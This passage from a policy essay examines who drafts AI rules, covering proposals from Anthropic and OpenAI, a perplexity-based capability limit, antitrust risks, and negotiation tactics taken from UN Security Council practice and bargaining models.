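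It is also unclear whether the principles will become a starting point for Congress. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that a law could specify risk reports in a way that would keep a determined company from gaming them. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy.

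### A limit on predicting text

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a set level of AI capability until they could better understand and monitor their models. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not propose an initial limit or a starting date, according to Business Standard. OpenAI adopted the idea on 30 November and suggested that the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, Anews reports.

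To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one piece at a time and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two correct pieces. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit of 4 would forbid models that score below 4.

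A shared number could work as a focal point because it is much simpler than a list of dangerous abilities. Developers already track how well their models predict text during training, so they could tell when a model was nearing the limit. The best existing model is also an obvious starting point, since "no further than today" is easy to understand and remember. But the experiments on focal points suggest that an obvious limit may not be enough if it affects developers unequally, which could happen in several ways.

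For example, models split text into pieces differently, which affects their perplexity. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. One splits it into 250 pieces and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into 200 larger pieces and has a perplexity of about 5.7. If developers had to stop when perplexity fell below 5, only the first developer would have to stop, although both models predict the passage equally well. Drafters could fix this by averaging over letters instead of pieces, if someone noticed the problem.

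Choosing a neutral test text is harder. A model trained heavily on computer code will reach the limit sooner on a test made of code than on one made of novels. Unlike on most tests, developers would want to score badly on this one. They might propose texts that their models handle poorly, or submit a weaker version of a model, so an outsider would probably need to run the test.

Perplexity also doesn't measure some of what makes a model useful or dangerous. After learning to predict text, models go through further training that can make them much better at long tasks without making them better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would constrain a developer that relies on the first stage more than one that relies on later training. Pachocki may have mentioned "other measurements" to address this, but the parties would then have to agree on how much weight to give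 each one.

The level of the limit matters too. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 4.2 and a rival's scores 4.8. A limit of 4 would soon stop the leader and let the rival nearly catch up, while a limit of 3 would let both continue for longer. The leader would prefer 3 unless it expected to pass the monitoring test before the rival did.

That test could favour some business models over others. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't see what people do with their copies. Such a developer might never qualify to go beyond the limit if "monitoring" means watching a model in use, but it could qualify if the term means understanding the model before release. OpenAI's short proposal doesn't specify which meaning applies, so whoever writes the definition could decide whether open models can stay at the frontier.

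### The texts side by side

| Text | Who is covered | Who evaluates | Who can stop a release | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | Developers of models that meet its benchmarks | Qualified outside auditors, and possibly the body itself | Not settled | Not settled |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | An external auditor that each company chooses | The company | No penalties, but the Federal Trade Commission might act on broken promises |
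| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Legal duties and court orders |
| Amodei's principles | Frontier developers | Government agencies, authorised testers and embedded evaluators | Government regulators | Nothing until Congress passes a law |
| OpenAI's common limit | Developers that agree to it | Not specified | Each developer, by keeping its promise | Nothing specified |

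Only two of the five texts would let anyone outside the industry stop a release, and both would need an act of Congress. Those two also differ enough that "supports regulation" is a vague description of a developer's position.

### Knowledge, speed and an empty desk

The best argument for letting developers write the first draft is that they know things regulators don't, such as which tests work on current models and which safeguards users easily defeat. According to the National Law Review, detailed government rules could also quickly become obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and independent tests might last longer.

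A drafter can use developers' technical knowledge without letting them write the first draft. The independent chairs who wrote the European code asked companies in separate workshops which measures were unworkable. Some of the most important decisions also aren't technical. Engineers have no special expertise in whether a government should act at $100 million of damage or at $1 billion, and Anthropic took its figures from California law rather than from its own research.

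Developers can also move quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can respond, and Congress has still not passed a federal AI law. Yet Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill three months before Anthropic's became public, so legislators were not waiting for a company to write one. A quick draft also does little good if the resulting law is hard to update. Hashim points out that Anthropic's bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so stricter federal rules would need another act of Congress.

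A legislature can write a rigid text as easily as a company can, and the FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the same problem. One provision would override state laws for three years, which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Developers can also argue they are filling a gap, since the White House told three of them to agree among themselves first. This is a good reason to propose technical standards for testing, but a weaker one for a company to write the law on when the government may stop its models, because Congress already had a text on that subject.

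### Barriers, weak audits and antitrust

Smaller competitors object that developers who write the rules can favor companies like themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. The Cato Institute notes that smaller companies had no say in the White House accord, even though courts might treat it as the normal standard of care.

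Size thresholds help by exempting most small companies, but a company that grows past the threshold faces the full set of duties. If, for illustration, compliance costs a fixed $50 million a year, it takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A large developer might willingly accept an expensive rule because of this difference, though the difference doesn't prove that this is its motive. Expensive tests may also be the only ones that work, and a drafter could reduce the burden on smaller companies by making large ones pay for shared testing tools.

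Weak enforcement worries people who would otherwise like the developers' proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' own safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, and clear rules about who decides. Hot Air claims that Anthropic's allies would control the organisations that check its competitors. It offers little evidence for this, but funding and personal ties between developers and evaluators are a fair reason to require disclosure.

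FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. Defenders of self-regulation can point to FINRA, but the three AI companies have copied only the private part of this arrangement. Without compulsory membership and federal supervision, a developer that dislikes a ruling could leave. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

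Antitrust law is a further problem for any agreement among competitors. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipes that protect electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its standard. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their actions, even though governments routinely adopted the standard into law. A body in which three developers write the tests for everyone else could face the same accusation if it kept rivals out.

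A shared limit on capability raises the more basic question of whether competitors can legally agree to hold back their products. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would endanger public safety. Developers could reply that their limit addresses a specific danger and doesn't fix prices. Courts often allow safety standards that competitors write together, but nobody knows how they would treat an agreement not to build more capable AI.

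Companies can reduce the legal risk by making separate promises or by inviting their rivals to help write the standard. They would have more protection if Congress expressly permitted the agreement, or if a regulator set the limit, as Amodei's fifth principle would allow.

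## Which rules and tactics limit a drafter's advantage?

A drafter's advantage shrinks when someone else can write a competing text, or when the other parties can refuse the drafter's text without losing much. Neutral chairs and open rules, which allow amendments, both help limit the advantage. Rival drafts, joint drafters, domestic ratification and expiry dates can also limit it, though each can backfire.

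Much of the evidence on shared drafting comes from the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Most of the Council's subjects have a regular drafter, whom diplomats call the penholder. France, Britain and the United States write or co-write the texts on 34 of 45 active subjects, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026). They have often settled a draft with China and Russia before the ten elected members saw it. *Written evidence submitted by Andrea Knapp (UKU0001)*, given to the British parliament and based partly on interviews with 75 diplomats, reports that drafters' preferences frequently survive into the final resolution. But the three countries also have vetoes, money and large diplomatic missions, so drafting can't explain all of their influence.

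### Rival drafts submitted together

If two parties submit drafts at the same time, neither is the obvious starting point. Someone then has to combine them or choose one, and the method affects what the parties write.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a government prefers a strictness of 90, a developer prefers 40, and a panel splits the difference between their drafts. The government will write 100 and the developer 0, because each wants to move the result toward its preference. The result is 50, and neither draft is a serious proposal.

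A panel that must choose one draft unchanged gives both parties a reason to be moderate. Suppose it picks the draft closer to its own view, which both parties think is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 80. If the developer writes 50, the government does best to write 80. Each draft then wins half the time, and the average result is 65. If the government wrote 90, it would win only a third of the time, and the average would fall to about 63. Writing 70 would lower the average by the same amount, even though the government would win two thirds of the time. The developer does best to write 50 for the same reason. If both knew the panel's view was between 60 and 70, the developer would write 60 and the government would write 70.

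Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes by having a panel choose between the figures the two sides submit. It helps that a salary is a single number and that both sides accept the panel. The United States and China have nobody they would both trust to choose between their drafts.

The Security Council has no such panel either. Carne Ross, who served in the British delegation from 1997 to 2002, described a "race" to circulate preliminary drafts, according to the website of Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws's *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. Regular penholders emerged largely to stop France, Britain and the United States from competing in this way, and the practice has since become a near-monopoly on first drafts.

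Rival drafts still appear, and members sometimes merge them. In June 2011 the United States and Russia each circulated a text to renew the peacekeeping mission on the Golan Heights. The American draft covered Syrian politics at length, while the Russian one kept to the technical language of earlier years. The merged text included events in the mission's area but left out the demonstrations against the Syrian government. The two countries have drafted the renewals together ever since, including throughout Syria's civil war.

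A rival text may achieve little when nobody merges the drafts. According to Security Council Report, Russia has often put its own draft to a vote without the usual negotiation. Most of these drafts failed, and Russia vetoed many of the Western ones. In those cases, each side could say it had proposed something, but the Council adopted nothing.

### Joint and rotating drafters

Joint drafters have to settle their differences before anyone else sees the text. In 2024 Mozambique drafted the UN Security Council's texts on Central Africa jointly with Britain, and it reportedly helped win Russia's support for a statement that the Council had failed to agree on since 2019.

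*Twin diplomacy* (Knapp, 2025) examines who wrote 300 Council drafts on humanitarian emergencies from 1990 to 2018. States tended to write with politically similar partners. The study found tentative evidence that drafts by more diverse groups passed more often and were rarely vetoed. But diverse groups may form mainly on subjects where agreement is easier, in which case the partnership would not be the cause of the drafts' success.

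A powerful drafter can also share drafting without giving up much control. Permanent members of the UN Security Council decide when to share it and often pick partners who already agree with them. The United States and Slovenia were joint drafters on Ukraine in 2025, but the United States alone wrote the only Ukraine resolution adopted that year. All five European members, including Slovenia, abstained, partly because the text didn't mention Russia's full-scale invasion. In data that end in 2023, Helou and Hosli (2026), in *Dynamics of Co-Sponsorship across Member Categories in the United Nations Security Council*, find a recent trend towards more independent authorship by France, Britain and the United States.

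Under rotation, the right to draft passes to another party. In the earlier example, the government prefers 90, the developer prefers 40, and the default is 10. If only the government can draft, it gets 70. But if the developer can write the next draft after refusing this one, it can propose 40, which the government would accept. If the developer would lose a tenth of its 30-point gain by waiting a round, it accepts nothing above 43 now, so drafting first gains the government 3 points instead of 30.

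Taking turns as proposer limits the government's advantage here, but the result is far from the middle because the government still needs an agreement more than the developer does. The order of turns can also create a new advantage, since the last proposer may dominate if the parties can keep replacing an accepted text.

### One party writes two texts and the other chooses

A drafter could write two texts and let another party choose between them. This is similar to how two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The child who cuts makes the pieces equal because they will get whichever one is left.

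The simplest version of this rule fails on the strictness scale because both parties have to live with the same text, whereas children dividing a cake each get a different piece. The government could write drafts at 69 and 70, and the developer would have no real choice.

The rule works better if the two texts must be equally far above and below an agreed midpoint, such as 65. If the government writes 50 and 80, the developer picks 50. If it writes 60 and 70, the developer picks 60. The government should therefore write 65 in both. If the developer drafts, the government will pick the stricter text, so the developer also writes 65 in both. Who drafts then no longer matters, but the parties will fight over the midpoint instead. If they calculate it from the ideals they declare, the developer will declare 0 and the government 100, and the midpoint will be 50.

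Dividing up duties is closer to cutting a cake. Suppose developers A and B must build a shared set of cybersecurity and biology tests. The table shows what it would cost each developer to do all the work on each subject.

| | Cybersecurity tests | Biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost to A** | 60 | 40 |
| **Cost to B** | 30 | 70 |

A divides the work into two packages and B chooses which one to do. If A doesn't know B's costs, it can protect itself by making packages that would each cost A 50. One contains five sixths of the cybersecurity work, and the other contains everything else. B takes the first, which costs it only 25, and A does the second, which costs it 50.

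If A knows B's costs, it can put all the cybersecurity work and two sevenths of the biology work in one package, and the rest of the biology work in the other. Both packages then cost B 50, so B will choose the first if A makes it slightly smaller. A is left with the second, which costs it about 29. The drafter therefore does better when it knows the chooser's costs, while the chooser does better when the drafter doesn't know them.

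The law of the sea convention uses a rule of this kind for seabed mining. An applicant proposes two areas of equal estimated value, and the international authority chooses which one to reserve for itself and developing countries. This protects the authority even if the applicant knows more about the minerals. The rule is harder to apply to an AI standard, because mining sites can be divided but a standard consists largely of rules that everyone has to share.

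### Negotiators with tied hands

A party can also limit a drafter's advantage by making its own consent harder to get. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who observed that a government free to accept any deal may be "unable to make any position stick". In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international talks as two-level games, in which a negotiator bargains with both foreign counterparts and domestic groups and needs an agreement that both will accept.

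Suppose country A wants a standard of 90, and its negotiator would accept anything above the default of 10. Country B writes the draft. It would accept anything up to 70 but prefers 40, so it proposes 40. If A's legislature will ratify nothing below 60, B has to propose 60 to get an agreement, so A gains 20 points because its negotiator has less freedom. If the legislature insists on 80, B refuses and the standard stays at 10 for both countries.

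Clark and colleagues use the same idea to explain why Europe often did well in trade talks with the United States. In the Kennedy Round of 1963 to 1967, the outcome favoured a new six-country European market over a much stronger United States. They argue that Europe's unusual institutions gave its negotiators extra bargaining power.

Theorists disagree about how often negotiators benefit from constraints on what they can accept, such as ratification requirements. Clark and colleagues report that Milner and Rosendorff found this advantage only under quite limited conditions, while Clark and Duchesne, who made different assumptions about what each side knows, found it more widely. In a later model by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys, ratification requirements consistently help negotiators if the people who ratify also act strategically.

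A constraint helps a negotiator only if the other side believes in it. The US Senate's power over treaties was a credible constraint at the Paris climate conference because it was public knowledge. An AI company's negotiator who says the board would never agree is less convincing, because outsiders can't easily find out what the board would accept. Both sides can also bind themselves in this way, which risks deadlock just as conflicting public vows do.

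### Why a supermajority helps and a committee may not

The number of people who must ratify also matters when a deal benefits some members of a group more than others. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that divide a fixed gain and must each ratify the result. A group whose rule requires a larger majority gets more in total and divides it more equally among its members. The group's size does not affect its total.

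Suppose five countries negotiate as a group, and each will vote for a draft that gives it 10 units. A foreign drafter needs to offer only 30 units in total if it needs three votes, but 40 if it needs four.

Delegation increases the drafter's advantage. If a group lets a few members handle the talks, the others know they will never get to shape a deal in their own favour, so they settle for less. The drafter can then get a better deal from the whole group.

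Sethi illustrates both effects with the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico. The United States received more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more from the Colorado River, most of which would have gone to California. The Senate had delegated important parts of the negotiation to a committee chaired by Senator Tom Connally of Texas. But the treaty needed the votes of 64 of 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could favour some states over others. The treaty is consistent with the model but doesn't test it, because nobody knows what Mexico would have offered under a different rule.

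Smaller AI developers who let a few large companies negotiate for them could end up in California's position. A demanding ratification rule would protect them better, but it can also keep a party out of an agreement. The US Senate's two-thirds rule, for example, has helped keep the United States out of the law of the sea convention.

### Agreements that expire

An expiry clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, whereas a review clause only obliges them to discuss it. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, argues that states limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure who will gain from it over time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, with a review every five years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, after seeing how it worked.

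An expiry date prevents a first draft from becoming a permanent default. In the earlier consensus example, once the standard was set at 20, the party at 20 could veto any change. If the standard expired and the default returned to 10, that party would accept anything up to 30. A review clause would not have this effect, because the standard of 20 would stay in force during the talks. Such a clause may achieve little. The United Nations Charter provides for a review conference, but it has never taken place.

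But expiry also restores the bad default that makes a drafter powerful, so it can shift the advantage from the first drafter to whoever writes the renewal. Security Council Report notes that regular drafters sometimes see long negotiations as a tactical disadvantage because they give other members more time to raise difficult issues. In 2024 China and Russia accused the Western drafters of imposing artificial deadlines.

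Combining expiry with rotation would spread this advantage. If the government and the developer took turns drafting a standard that lapsed every year, they would alternate between 70 and 40. That may be fairer over time, but companies could hardly rebuild their testing programmes each year.

A text with an expiry date can also lapse while most parties still want it. The Council's sanctions on Mali ended in 2023 after Russia vetoed their renewal, and the following year another Russian veto ended the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. When talks run late, the Council often extends the old text briefly, as it did in March 2026 when it gave its Afghanistan mission three more months.

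### When nobody knows whom a rule will favour

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree on fairer rules when they can't foresee how those rules will affect them. In 1989, Oran Young made a similar argument about international agreements. A drafter that doesn't know its future position has less reason to write a one-sided text.

Suppose a one-sided rule is worth 10 to the leading developer and 2 to its rival, while a neutral rule is worth 7 to each. A drafter with an even chance of being the leader expects 6 from the one-sided rule, so it writes the neutral one. It prefers the one-sided rule only if its chance of leading is above 62.5%.

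A long-lasting agreement will probably be fairer, because the distant future is harder to predict. But James Fearon argued in 1998 that a long time horizon, while it can help states enforce an agreement, also gives them more reason to hold out for better terms before they sign.

Suppose the government offers a standard of 60 and the developer, which prefers 40, hopes to get 50 by holding out for a year. During that year, the default of 10 applies, which is 10 points further from the developer's preference than the offer was. If holding out works, the standard is 10 points closer to that preference in every remaining year. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of working is more than one in two when the agreement ends in three years, or more than one in ten when it ends in eleven.

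Whether a longer agreement makes developers more impartial or gives them more reason to fight probably depends on the clause. Leading AI developers are often only months apart, so none can be sure whether a rule favouring the leader would help or hurt it in five years. But a developer whose business depends on releasing open models already knows that a ban on them would hurt it, so a longer agreement would give it more reason to fight the ban and little reason to be impartial.

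### When to leave the draft to somebody else

Some parties would rather not write the first draft, and the conference paper *Why not hold the pen* (2026) gives three reasons: to save effort, to shift blame if the talks fail, and to preserve national sovereignty. Russia and China write few Security Council resolutions, and members of the African Union often leave drafting to officials or independent experts. Mitacs, a Canadian research funder, describes a closely related project whose premise is that a state can more easily veto or ignore a decision it didn't draft.

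Drafting a good text takes considerable effort. Global Observatory's *Sharing the Pen in the UN Security Council* (2023) cites a recommendation that an elected member should have 10 or 11 experts working only on Council business. If a gain of 15 points of strictness would just justify the effort of drafting, it is worth doing when the right to draft is worth 30 points, but not when a better default has cut that value to 10.

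A party can sometimes influence a text with fewer staff by advising the drafter instead of helping to write it. The Council's three African members have at times preferred this to drafting jointly. Advising also lets them argue for their own priorities without balancing everyone's interests. A government with few AI specialists could do the same by preparing detailed comments on two or three clauses.

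Leaving the draft to others can also look like neglect. Knapp reports that elected members pushed Britain to act on Yemen by telling it, "Either you do it or we do it". That threat works only if they can write a credible text themselves.

A drafter also exposes itself to criticism, as Denmark did with its leaked climate text and Anthropic with its draft bill. A government that would accept any of several versions of an agreement may do better to let a party that others distrust less write the first draft.

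### The price in time

Most of these remedies slow the talks. Two drafters need approval from two capitals, and somebody has to reconcile rival texts. A typical Security Council renewal takes two or three weeks. In February 2025, after a dispute over who should draft, two pairs of countries circulated rival texts on the Afghanistan mission within a day of each other. China merged the texts and Denmark joined it in leading the talks, which continued until mid-March. The Council's attempts to agree on drafting guidelines failed in 2018 and 2021, and the version it adopted in 2023 took several months to negotiate.

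Delays like these matter more when the subject is changing quickly. The European code for general-purpose AI took about ten months from its opening meeting to its final text. At the rate of progress the United Nations panel reported, the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle grows by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in that time. A carefully shared draft could then set tests for models that developers have already replaced.

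Delay also hurts some parties more than others. A developer content with the default can request another round of comments on grounds of fairness, while a government worried about the next model has a reason to accept a text it dislikes rather than wait. To reduce this problem, the parties could let one drafter write a short interim standard that expires early, then require rival drafts for its replacement. The interim drafter would still have some advantage, especially if the others became used to its definitions, but it could not keep its text in force by refusing to negotiate.
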